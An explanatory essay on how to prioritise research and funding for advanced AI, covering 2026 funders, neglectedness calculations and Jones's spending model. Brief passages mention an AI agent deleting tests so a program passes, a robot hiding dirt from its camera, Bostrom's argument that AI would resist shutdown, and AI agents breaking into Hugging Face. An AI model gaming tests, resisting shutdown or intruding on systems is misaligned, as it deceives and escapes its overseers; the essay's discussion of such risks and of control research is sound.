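# Setting Priorities for the Transition to Advanced AI: What Research and Funding Should Emphasise

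## The choices, who makes them, and where the money goes now

Setting priorities for advanced AI means deciding which preparations for very capable AI systems should get money, staff and political support. These systems range from those that companies are building now to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some people worry most about harms that AI products already cause, others about engineered pandemics or machines that escape human control. They propose different projects, which together would cost far more than anyone can pay.

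Money, skilled people, computing power and political attention are all scarce. Money is the easiest to count. Skilled people take longer to find, since a researcher needs years of training to lead a project, and hiring one usually takes her from another useful job. Computing power limits which experiments are possible, because findings about a small model may not hold for a large one, and the companies that sell AI own most of the large ones. Political attention is the time of ministers, legislators and officials, who can get only a few bills passed in a session.

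The British government made such a choice publicly in October 2026. It allocated £165 million to detecting and countering biological threats, £130 million to two cyber-defence projects, an additional £120 million to the AI Security Institute (the government's research body for AI risks), and £10 million a year to studying how AI will affect jobs, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Somebody had to judge that work on biological threats deserved more than testing AI models. There is no common unit for comparing the two, so the judgement rests on guesses about how likely and how bad each harm is, and how much the next million pounds would do to prevent it.

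### Kinds of work

Capabilities research aims mainly to make AI systems able to do more. For example, a team might train a language model on thousands of programming exercises, with a computer checking the answers, so that the model can finish longer jobs.

Safety research is technical work whose main aim is to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, misuse or pursuit of wrong goals. In one example from the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, cyber attack specialists and AI specialists prompt a model by hand to find the most help a skilled attacker could get from it and the least human input an AI agent needs to complete a task.

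Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. Working out how to train the agent to repair the program, or to admit that it cannot, is alignment work. Building a monitor that catches the deletion is also safety research, but researchers usually classify it as "control", which means limiting the damage a system can do even if its goals differ from what people intend.

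AI governance covers the laws, institutions, company policies and agreements that shape how people build and use AI, along with research on them. Examples include a statute that requires developers to submit models to outside testers before release, and a study of whether such a statute would work. Funders also speak of resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harms that AI causes or makes easier. The pathogen surveillance in the British package is an example of resilience work.

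The same work can fall into different categories depending on its aim. The AI Security Institute, for example, has a research team that improves the performance of models after their original training, as a capabilities team would. It does this so that its tests show the most a model can do, because testing a poorly tuned model would understate the danger. Readers of a budget line marked "safety" therefore need to know what the funder meant by the word.

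### Who decides, and what each can fund

AI companies are in the strongest position because they own the models and much of the computing power. They can run safety experiments on a system before anyone outside has seen it, and they can hold back a release without waiting for a law. But they are badly placed to provide an independent check on themselves. Wojciech Zaremba co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and now runs a grant programme at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he credits AI companies with investing substantially in model safety but still wants independent institutions to evaluate it. Companies do pay for some outside work. OpenAI put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the AI Security Institute. The fund had gathered over £27 million by the time the UK government published *OpenAI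 and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

Unlike donors, governments can pass laws and draw on classified information about threats. The AI Security Institute looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes worse, and that a government-backed body is best placed to remedy. It has the usual weaknesses of the public sector. In Smith's interview *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), Alexander Berger, who heads the largest foundation in the field, said that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff and that governments move more slowly than philanthropy.

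Berger has an interest in that comparison, but his account of what foundations are for is useful. He thinks they should back causes that have a strong ethical argument but would not win a majority of voters or find paying customers. In his view, Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, would not exist without foundation money. When AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. A foundation can pay for such expertise years before a regulator wants it. But it cannot compel a company to do anything, and American tax law bars charitable foundations from backing candidates and penalises private foundations for earmarking grants for lobbying.

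Foundations also share their founders' interests. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth consists largely of its stake in OpenAI, so it has more money to fund checks on AI companies when OpenAI's value rises. Other funders have tried to limit their financial interest in AI companies. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of grantmakers by the online funding platform Manifund, the Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient Giving, which Berger heads, invests in AI and biosecurity companies but by default donates its stakes to a malaria charity.

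Individual donors face the fewest restrictions, and in many countries they can give to political campaigns as well as to research. Most lack the time to investigate what they fund, so some hire advisers and others use open platforms such as Manifund's, where donors had given about $7 million to some 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026. A much larger group of donors may emerge, because staff and early backers of AI companies hold shares that they can sell once the companies go public. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. When Smith wrote, in early September 2026, both companies planned to list later that year. Berger estimates that if donors spent a tenth of the $370 billion each year, they would give around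 $40 billion a year across all causes. Nobody knows how much of the money will go to anything related to AI risk.

Researchers also set priorities by choosing where to work. Geoffrey Irving, whom the AI Security Institute lists as its chief scientist, is to lead Resolution, a new alignment organisation with a $160 million foundation grant. A move like that doesn't appear in any budget, but it shifts the field's priorities about as much as a large grant does.

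### How the field came to have priorities

For most of the history of AI, there was hardly any safety research or funding to allocate. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a timeline of events in the field, has very few entries before 2012 and 2013 and many more between 2015 and 2017, though the counts partly reflect how thoroughly its compilers collected events. As late as 2017, the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, put total spending on AI safety at about $9 million.

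The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a wide audience with *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a machine far more capable than people could pursue goals its makers never meant to give it, and that almost any goal would give it reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. In the closing chapter, he recommended working on problems whose solutions people will need before such a machine exists. He singled out strategic analysis, meaning the search for considerations that would change the whole plan, and building a community of capable people and donors who take the matter seriously. This advice was for philosophers and philanthropists, and an engineer reading it in 2014 would have found little to act on.

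In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter that thousands of people, many of them AI researchers, later signed. An accompanying paper by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, listed research topics in the economic effects of AI, law and ethics, and computer science. The computer science topics were verification, validity, security and control. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validity means that the specification captures what people wanted. Security means preventing outsiders from tampering with the system, and control means that people can still correct it after it has gone wrong. The paper covers all four topics for both the near term and the long term, so it evidently treats the two as parts of one research programme, though later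 writers often treated them as rival camps. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million, and within the year it had awarded about $7 million to 37 projects.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, narrowed the list to accidents that a machine learning researcher could study with ordinary tools. Its running example is a cleaning robot. The robot might break a vase in its path (a harmful side effect) or earn its reward by hiding dirt from its own camera (reward hacking). Its owner cannot check every decision, so it has to learn from scarce feedback, a problem the paper named scalable oversight. It might also try something dangerous while learning, or carry habits from an office into a factory where they do harm. The paper left out economics and law, which Russell and his co-authors had put on the list.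 Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, and much of the technical work that foundations now pay for descends from the paper's list of problems.

### The allocation in 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It set out its AI spending in September 2026 in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The OpenAI Foundation's chair announced its main pledge in March (Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* gives a figure for the British state's wider spending on AI. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collects companies' own forecasts of their capital spending, meaning spending on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets.

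| Source of money | Amount | What it covers | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI | $168 million in 2024; $351 million in 2025; on track for over $1 billion in 2026 | Technical safety, security and field-building | Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $30 million in 2024; $65 million in 2025; over $150 million in 2026 by September | Biological risks from any source | Coefficient Giving |
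| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion in the year from March 2026; $25 billion in the longer run | The $1 billion: disease research, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. The $25 billion: disease research and AI resilience | Taylor |
| Eleven smaller grantmakers | About $157 million in 2025; about $600 million expected in 2026 | AI safety, broadly understood | Sum of estimates by Manifund |
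| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Testing of models, safety research, grants | AI Security Institute; HM Treasury |
| UK Research and Innovation | £1.6 billion over 2026–2030 | AI research and applications of all kinds | UK government |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion in 2026 | All capital spending | Fitzgerald |

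The bottom row is far larger than the others. Four companies plan to spend about $2 billion a day on capital projects, so Coefficient's AI grants for a whole year equal roughly twelve hours of their spending. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the total for five companies at as much as $828 billion. These sums show the scale of spending but are a poor measure of capabilities research. They include warehouses and ordinary cloud services, most of the new chips will serve paying customers, and some will run safety experiments. The ratio between these rows also does not show what share safety should get.

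Coefficient's commitments are growing quickly. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Some of these commitments run for years, so actual spending will lag behind the amount committed. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which gathers data on AI progress, $68 million over three. Totals also depend on what is included. Manifund adds up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds and gets $409 million for 2025, while Coefficient reports $351 million. One of those two funds covers global catastrophic risks in general.

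Most of what the OpenAI Foundation has announced so far from its planned $1 billion is for other purposes. Zaremba mentions $100 million for research on disease. Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026) reports over $125 million more for scientific datasets, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports $50 million for 163 local nonprofits. Zaremba reported in June that more than $130 million in resilience grants were close to final, and part of that programme concerns young people's use of AI. By 1 November the Foundation had not published a list of the recipients. Manifund guesses that $250 million will go to AI safety in 2026. OpenAI's nonprofit gave away only $7.6 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*.

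The Foundation's totals do not include the $1 billion that OpenAI the company has pledged for the cyber defence of essential services. This pledge consists of AI tools, training and technical help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Pledges in kind are common among AI companies. The chip maker Nvidia values the computing power it has promised to British research on the safety and security of AI agents at $250 million over five years, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new biosecurity laboratory. Because the companies set the prices themselves, the credits may cost them much less than their stated value.

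The thirteen grantmakers in Manifund's table expect to give about $1.85 billion in total in 2026, up from about $570 million in 2025. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. Even fewer people make the decisions than that share suggests, because Moskovitz also supplies $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker for long-term survival, recommended in its main round this year. Most of the rest comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

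Britain's institute describes itself as the largest government team for AI safety and security research. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its regular budget is only about a sixth of the £400 million a year that UK Research and Innovation, the state's main research funder, will spend on AI in general. How much the October increase changes that depends on how many years the £120 million has to last.

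The number of people working on AI safety is growing more slowly than the funding. In 2022, the equivalent of about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 100 on non-technical work such as governance. The best recent count, from 2025, found about 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. The field nearly tripled in three years, while Coefficient's commitments are on course to rise sixfold in two years. Training programmes expect to produce another 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows in 2026, most of them junior. Coefficient itself complains that the field has "more promising projects than there are people to work on them".

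The largest gap in these figures is safety spending inside AI companies. There appears to be no published total for the industry, though this spending may well exceed everything that foundations give. One difficulty is deciding what counts as safety spending. Training a chatbot to follow instructions faithfully is alignment work, but it also makes a product that people will buy, so two honest accountants could report very different sums for the same company. Safety and product teams also use the same chips, which makes spending on computing power hard to divide between them.

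The table omits other money too. Coefficient makes some grants that it does not publish, and Manifund does not know their total. University researchers study AI safety using general science budgets. The table also has no row for political donations or for China, whose government and companies build some of the world's strongest models.

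## How to compare the value of one more dollar across problems

A funder choosing between AI safety and pandemic protection needs to compare their marginal value, meaning the good that the next dollar would do in each. Knowing which field has done more good so far helps little with this. Hardly anyone can observe marginal value directly, so people who set priorities usually estimate it from a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness. Coefficient Giving created this method, and *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, defines each quantity numerically.

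### Three ratios

Importance is the good done by solving a given percentage of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that people solve when resources rise by a given percentage. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra dollar raises the resources. Multiplied together, they give:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

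"% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once above the line and once below it, so both cancel. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher, wrote the same product with derivatives in his 2016 talk *Prospecting for Gold*. He called splitting the value into these factors mathematically trivial, but defended it because the factors are easier to measure and interpret than the whole. The equation holds for any problem, so it cannot be used to rank problems until someone supplies numbers.

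Adding one dollar to R dollars raises resources by the fraction 1/R. If V is the value of solving the whole problem and k is its tractability, then:

value of the next dollar = V × k ÷ R

If k stays the same as spending grows, each doubling of spending solves the same share of the problem, so total progress rises with the logarithm of R. Going from $100 million to $200 million achieves the same progress as going from $10 million to $20 million but costs ten times as much. The next dollar therefore does a tenth as much good in a field with ten times the money.

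### Why returns might be logarithmic

The everyday explanation for diminishing returns is that people do the easiest and most useful things first. In Cotton-Barratt's example from AI safety, the first book on superintelligence mattered much more than the 101st would.

In 2014 Cotton-Barratt gave a more exact reason, which applies to research problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to the nearest factor of ten. If a solution will cost between $100 million and $10 billion, and the true cost seems equally likely to be above or below $1 billion, then searching the lower range costs $900 million and searching the upper range costs $9 billion, for the same chance of success. If a field has spent z dollars without success, and the solution could plausibly cost at most y dollars, the chance that the next dollar solves the problem is 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z)), where ln is the natural logarithm. With $100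 million spent and a ceiling of $10 billion, another $1 million has about a 0.22% chance of solving the problem. If the ceiling is really $100 billion, the chance is 0.14%, so a tenfold error in the ceiling changes the estimate by only about a third.

*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) turned this into a value per dollar and tried it on nuclear fusion. Cotton-Barratt guessed that the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion research, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is an even chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its present level. The benefit is then 1,000 × 0.5 ÷ (5 × ln 100), or about $22 per dollar. He also concluded that tractability usually matters less than the other two factors, because the logarithm shrinks differences in difficulty. This holds only for problems that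 are soluble and might turn out to be easy, which rules out perpetual motion, because it is impossible, and travel to other stars, because it is bound to be hard.

Evidence from real fields fits diminishing returns well and a logarithmic curve less closely. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) pointed out that American drug approvals have grown roughly linearly while spending on drug research has grown exponentially. A logarithmic curve predicts this, though he granted that there may be other causes. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* found that doubling chip density every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Returns may fall more slowly in young fields. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature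 fields, but with the square root of the total in new ones.

### A worked ranking

In an invented example, solving problem A would be worth 10 units of good, and A receives $1 billion a year. Solving problem B would be worth 2 units, and B receives $50 million a year. For both, 1% more spending solves 0.1% of the problem. On A, 1% is $10 million, which buys 0.01 units, or 0.001 units per million dollars. On B, 1% is $0.5 million, which buys 0.002 units, or 0.004 per million. B's next dollar does four times as much good as A's because B is a fifth as important but twenty times as neglected.

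B's lead disappears once it receives $200 million a year, since 2 ÷ 200 equals 10 ÷ 1,000. After that, five of every six new dollars should go to A. So the next $150 million should go to B, but A should still receive far more in total. Cotton-Barratt calls B's claim to the next dollars marginal priority and A's claim to the larger total absolute priority. Two people can disagree about whether A or B is "the bigger priority" simply because one means marginal and the other means absolute.

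Each row below changes one assumption in the starting case.

| Change | Value of B's next dollar, as a multiple of A's | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | B first |
| More spending solves only a tenth as much of B | 0.4 | Reversed |
| Spending on B achieves nothing below $200 million | 0 | Reversed |
| Companies also spend $450 million on B | 0.4 | Reversed |
| Companies also spend $1,000 million on A | 8 | B first |
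| Progress rises with the square root of spending | 0.9 | Narrowly reversed |

The ranking changes if B is less than a quarter as tractable as A. By 80,000 Hours' account, gaps of that size are common. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems*, which introduced the numerical definition of tractability, suggests that doubling the resources might remove 10–100% of the damage from an easy problem and 1% from a hard one.

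The threshold row depends on who is giving. Suppose work on B can't start until there is $200 million for a laboratory. A donor with $1 million achieves nothing there unless others fill the gap, while a donor with $150 million can fill it alone. If the laboratory then delivers all the progress that the logarithmic curve predicts for that money, the larger donor does about twice as much good as she would by giving the same sum to A. A threshold makes this difference only when people know roughly where it lies. If it could be anywhere across several factors of ten, the chance that any particular dollar crosses it follows the smooth curve again. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* warns against treating a guess about the threshold as certain, because that can greatly overstate the odds that one's own contribution will be decisive.

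Counting company spending reverses the ranking if the money goes to B and strengthens it if the money goes to A. The result also depends on how much a company's dollar should count. If only one in five of the $450 million helps with the problem the donor cares about, B's effective total is $140 million and B stays ahead by a factor of about 1.4. 80,000 Hours usually leaves such indirect effort out of R and lowers the tractability score instead, reasoning that companies will already have tried many of the promising approaches. Either method works if the analyst applies it to both problems.

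Philanthropic figures alone leave a serious gap for AI, because the companies' own safety spending is unknown. They can also overstate how neglected biosecurity is. Based on Coefficient Giving's 2025 commitments, biosecurity looks more than five times as neglected as AI. But the British package of October 2026 alone set aside more for biological threats than Coefficient committed in all of 2025, and many other governments and health agencies pay for related work.

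The square-root row assumes the same rate of progress in both problems. The value of the next dollar then falls with √R instead of R, so neglect gives B a much smaller advantage. AI safety is a young field, and its funders cannot rule this case out.

### When to pick one option and when to hold several

A donor with $10,000 barely changes R. Her gift raises B's funding from $50 million to $50.01 million, and B's next dollar still does four times as much good as A's. If she trusts the ranking and wants only to do the most expected good, she should give everything to B. *Against philanthropic diversification* makes this argument to small donors in general, who seldom fill a charity's budget, let alone a field's.

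A foundation with $300 million, by contrast, should give B the first $150 million and then divide the rest so that the next dollar does as much good in A as in B. In the example, B ends up with $175 million of the foundation's money and A with $125 million.

Coefficient Giving applied this reasoning to global health in July 2026, when it made a one-off increase in its 2026 commitment to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that the foundation expects more money in future and has therefore lowered its bar for grants. A health grant previously had to save a year of healthy life for about $50, and the limit is now $100. The foundation sent so much of the new money to GiveWell's recommendations because it thinks returns there fall more slowly than in the rest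 of its health portfolio. If the bar were higher in one of the two, moving money there would do more good without any extra spending.

Many small donors who read the same ranking can together give one problem too much. If 30,000 people each give $10,000 to B, its budget reaches $350 million, and its next dollar does little more than half as much good as A's. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* therefore recommends that members of a group first ask how the group's money and people should be spread, and then add to whichever part is furthest below its ideal share. It suggests 40% for the best area, 23% for the next one or two, 12% for research on priorities, 15% for neglected areas that might later prove best and 10% for work that will probably succeed. The figures are guesses, which 80,000 Hours says could move by ten percentage points or more. A group also has reasons to spread out besides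 diminishing returns. It learns from trying several things, and someone trained in medicine may do more good in biosecurity than in AI even if AI is the more pressing problem.

Tomasik (2013), in *When should altruists be financially risk averse*, limits the advice for small donors to large charities that can easily absorb more money. The first grant to a start-up may decide whether it exists, while later grants add less, so spreading money across several start-ups can do more good and teach more. Buchak, in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, questions the aim of maximising expected good. She argues that a donor who dislikes risk, or acting on probabilities she doesn't really know, can have good reason to divide even a modest sum.

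#### Correlated bets

Two bets are correlated when the same events tend to make both succeed or both fail. Suppose 100 donors each have $1 million for one field, and each puts it into an investment with an even chance of growing to $1.8 million or shrinking to $0.3 million. Each donor ends up with $1.05 million on average. If the investments are independent, the field receives about $105 million. If all 100 donors hold the same AI shares, the field receives either $180 million or $30 million. Under logarithmic returns, that gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed $73 million, because falling from $100 million to $30 million loses more good than rising to $180 million gains. 80,000 Hours therefore advises donors to hold different assets from the largest funder in their field. Following that advice would be costly for donors whose wealth comes from AI companies.

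Whether a philanthropist should prefer a gamble to a certain sum depends partly on the size of the stake. 80,000 Hours had described it as "totally rational" for a philanthropist to prefer a 10% chance of $15 billion to a certain $1 billion. After the collapse of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, Wiblin (2022) retracted this in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*. For niche causes, he leaned towards the certain $1 billion, though he thought one could argue for either. He would still choose a 10% chance of $15 million over a certain $1 million, because the larger sum would add less than 1% to the funding of the fields he cares about. Logarithmic returns support his view. In a field that already has $5 billion, the certain $1 billion does about 30% more expected good than the gamble, but when the amounts are in millions, the gamble does about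 50% more than the certain sum.

Grants, like investments, can be correlated. Twenty research projects that all depend on AI companies adopting their results would fail together if the companies had no reason to adopt them.

### How far to trust the estimates

Multiplying the guesses also multiplies their errors. Suppose each of the three guesses is typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent. The product is then typically wrong by a factor of about seven, and the comparison between two problems by about fifteen, so B's fourfold lead would mean very little. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because someone who is enthusiastic about a problem is likely to exaggerate its importance, tractability and neglectedness all at once. Three threefold errors in the same direction make a factor of 27. In *ITN 201*, Lizka Vaintrob calls the result "conclusion-laundering",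 in which an author's existing opinion looks like a calculation.

She also describes how the choice of a problem's boundaries can change the answer. An analyst may count the benefits of better decisions in every major institution, but count as spending only the work of people who describe their field as "improving institutional decision-making". The problem then looks huge and neglected. In another of her examples, a planner who intends to vaccinate 100 people expands the problem to include 100,000 others in a war zone whom nobody can reach, and importance rises a thousandfold. A common rule of thumb holds that tractability varies by no more than a factor of 100 between problems, so he cuts tractability by a factor of 100 and leaves neglectedness unchanged. The plan now scores ten times higher, although the money still goes to the same 100 people.

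This mistake is easy to make with broad AI problems. Someone might define "preparing for very advanced AI" to include dividing the resources of other planets fairly, which would add enormously to the problem's estimated value even though a grant today couldn't affect that division. Vaintrob proposes first deciding what the money would pay for, then counting only the part of the problem that such work could solve.

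#### When the effect could be negative

The formula gives a useful ranking only if funders know whether a project helps. Suppose a project has a 55% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 45% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Its expected value is +1. If the chances are reversed, its expected value is −1. An error about importance changes how much good a funder expects, but this small shift in probability turns what looked like the best use of her money into a bad one. The error matters more on neglected problems, because dividing by a small R magnifies harm as much as benefit. For example, the first group to lobby on a subject can shape how politicians see it for years, for better or worse.

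Such doubts are common inside the field. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Michael Dickens thinks that a large minority of people in AI safety are predictably making things worse, and he declines to support groups that he doesn't trust to prioritise reducing the risk of extinction. This is one donor's judgement, and other funders would exclude different groups.

Having many independent funders can make a harmful project more likely to be funded. If each of five funders has a 20% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and they judge independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one will pay for it. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues named this the unilateralist's curse. 80,000 Hours suggests following the median view within the group on risky projects, although this rule will also stop some good projects that only one funder understands.

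#### Problems that affect each other

Adding up separate scores is also misleading when progress on one problem changes the value of progress on another. For example, a technique for detecting deceptive AI systems may be worth little until a law or a customer makes companies use it, and the law may be worth little until the technique exists. The next dollar should then go to whichever is missing.

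Dickens's own giving shows how such links can override a ranking. He supposes an 80% chance that AI which serves human aims will also be good for animals, leaving a 20% chance of a bad outcome. Work on making AI good for animals gets far less than a fifth of the money that AI safety gets, so by the 1/R rule it looks like the better use of an extra dollar. He still gives to campaigns for a pause in AI development, because he considers them about as neglected and a pause would also leave more time to work on the outcome for animals.

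#### What can be measured

Donors can favour a problem just because its results are easy to count. Coefficient sees stronger feedback in GiveWell's work than in many other areas it funds, and *Most donors get risk wrong* notes that good monitoring is easier in global health than in other fields. Research provides much weaker feedback. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a person who divides a fixed amount of effort among approaches of unknown quality. A failure may mean that the approach was bad or that the whole problem is hard, and a funder faces the same uncertainty when an alignment project fails.

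80,000 Hours presents its framework partly as an answer to this bias. Ordinary cost-effectiveness studies need past results, which political advocacy and original research rarely have, but anyone can roughly estimate a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness. This answer is weaker for tractability, which is the hardest of the three to score and relies largely on expert judgement.

Defenders of the method concede most of the criticisms about precision. 80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when scores differ by at least four points, which is a factor of 100, and treats a gap of three points or less as a close call. B leads A by 1.2 points on that scale. The charity also doubts that the best problems are 10,000 times better than others, even where its scores imply it. It argues that the calculation is still useful because some differences are large enough to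 survive bad estimates, and because written assumptions let other people find the mistakes. Cotton-Barratt adds that funders who refuse to estimate still have to choose, and so make the same judgements without stating them.

These replies are convincing for problems that differ enormously in size or funding. They help less in choosing between two well-funded branches of AI safety, where a hundredfold gap is unlikely. Vaintrob would use the formula mainly to compare narrow problems of the same kind, such as malaria and diabetes. For speculative work, she suggests estimating what a particular project would achieve, for instance by comparing what a new research group could produce in three years with a project the funder already knows well.

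## How much to spend on safety compared with capabilities

Proposals for total spending on safety are hard to compare because they use different bases. Some people ask for a share of national income, others for a share of a company's computing power or of research budgets. Economists have worked out only the national income approach in any detail.

### What a lower risk of death is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the response to Covid-19. American output fell by nearly 4% as people stayed at home and businesses closed because of a disease with a death rate of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk of catastrophe from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. He grants that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown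 4% to be the right amount. The comparison is also loose because 0.3% is the death rate after people took precautions, and the risk they were trying to avoid was larger.

His second step uses the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use about that figure when they write safety rules. At that price, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, that is more than 5% of GDP a year. This is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk, and a programme that removes only part of it is worth proportionally less.

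If preventing a death is worth $10 million, a year of safety spending at 1% of GDP breaks even when it lowers each person's risk of death by about 0.009 percentage points, or 1 in 11,600. With GDP of $86,000 per person, 1% is $860, and $860 divided by $10 million is 0.000086. For the United States, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Spending that much would have to prevent about 31,000 deaths in expectation to break even.

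The calculation leaves out whether money can buy such a reduction. $310 billion is about 170 times what the thirteen grantmakers in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026. At $1 million per researcher, it would employ 310,000 people, while the AI safety field had about 1,100 in 2025. Most of the money would have to go to things that can absorb it faster, such as vaccine factories or better security for data centres. Their effect on the risk from AI is even harder to estimate than that of research.

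The calculation also doesn't settle whose estimate of the risk to use. If a death in ten years counts as much as one today, ten years of spending at 1% of GDP must lower the risk by about 0.086 percentage points in total to be worthwhile. The table shows what share of the risk that is for people with different estimates of it.

| Believed risk of dying because of AI within ten years | Part of that risk the programme must remove |
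|---|---|
| 0.1% | 86% |
| 1% | 8.6% |
| 5% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 0.9% |

A sceptic who believes the first row would need a nearly perfect programme. Jones mostly uses a risk of 1%, which is low by the standards of the field. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Their estimates were not limited to the next ten years, however, and publishing AI research does not imply skill at forecasting extinction.

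### Jones's model

In the full model, a typical person divides her income between consumption and reducing the risk. After a period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone or leaves them to live out their lives. She should spend on safety until the last dollar adds as much expected wellbeing there as it would have added as consumption. Jones rearranges that condition into a product:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

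Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so $10 million becomes about 180 years of an average American's consumption. Using values he considers low, 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk, Jones gets 1.8% of GDP.

For a more exact answer he needs a curve that links spending to risk:

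risk = unavoidable part + avoidable part × e^(−α × spending)

The constant α sets how quickly spending reduces the risk, and each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. In his main case, the risk starts at 1%, half of it is avoidable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. When he changes one assumption at a time, optimal spending ranges from 5.9% of GDP, if only a fifth of the risk is avoidable, to 29.5%, if people also care about one future generation as large as the present population.

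Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, including a starting risk between zero and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly when the risk was low and spending was ineffective. Raising the upper limit for the risk to 10% increased the average to 20.7%.

These results, from the March 2025 version of the paper, look far too high on the paper's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Jones appears to have mixed units. He measures income and spending over the whole ten-year period but values remaining life at about 120 times one year's consumption (lowered from 180 because people will be older by then). In ten-year units, the figure should be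 about 12.

The risk and the value of life enter the model only as a product, so cutting the value of life by a factor of ten has the same effect as cutting the risk by ten. The model then recommends no spending at a starting risk of 1%, as Jones reports for 0.1%. The 8.3% he reports for a risk of 0.5% now applies to a risk of 5%, and his 15.8% applies to a risk of 10%. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. The quick estimate of 1.8% of GDP falls to about 0.2%, and the averages from the simulations would also fall. Gilson repeated the 8% average in January 2026.

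There is still a good argument for spending much more than today, but it depends on early spending reducing the risk more than Jones assumes. On his curve, the first $310 billion lowers a 1% risk only to about 0.997%. That seems pessimistic, since returns are usually highest at the start and foundations spend about $2 billion a year on the problem. If the first $310 billion removed even a hundredth of the risk, it would pass the break-even test. Nobody has measured how the risk responds to spending, and this matters more to how much should be spent than the dollar value placed on a life.

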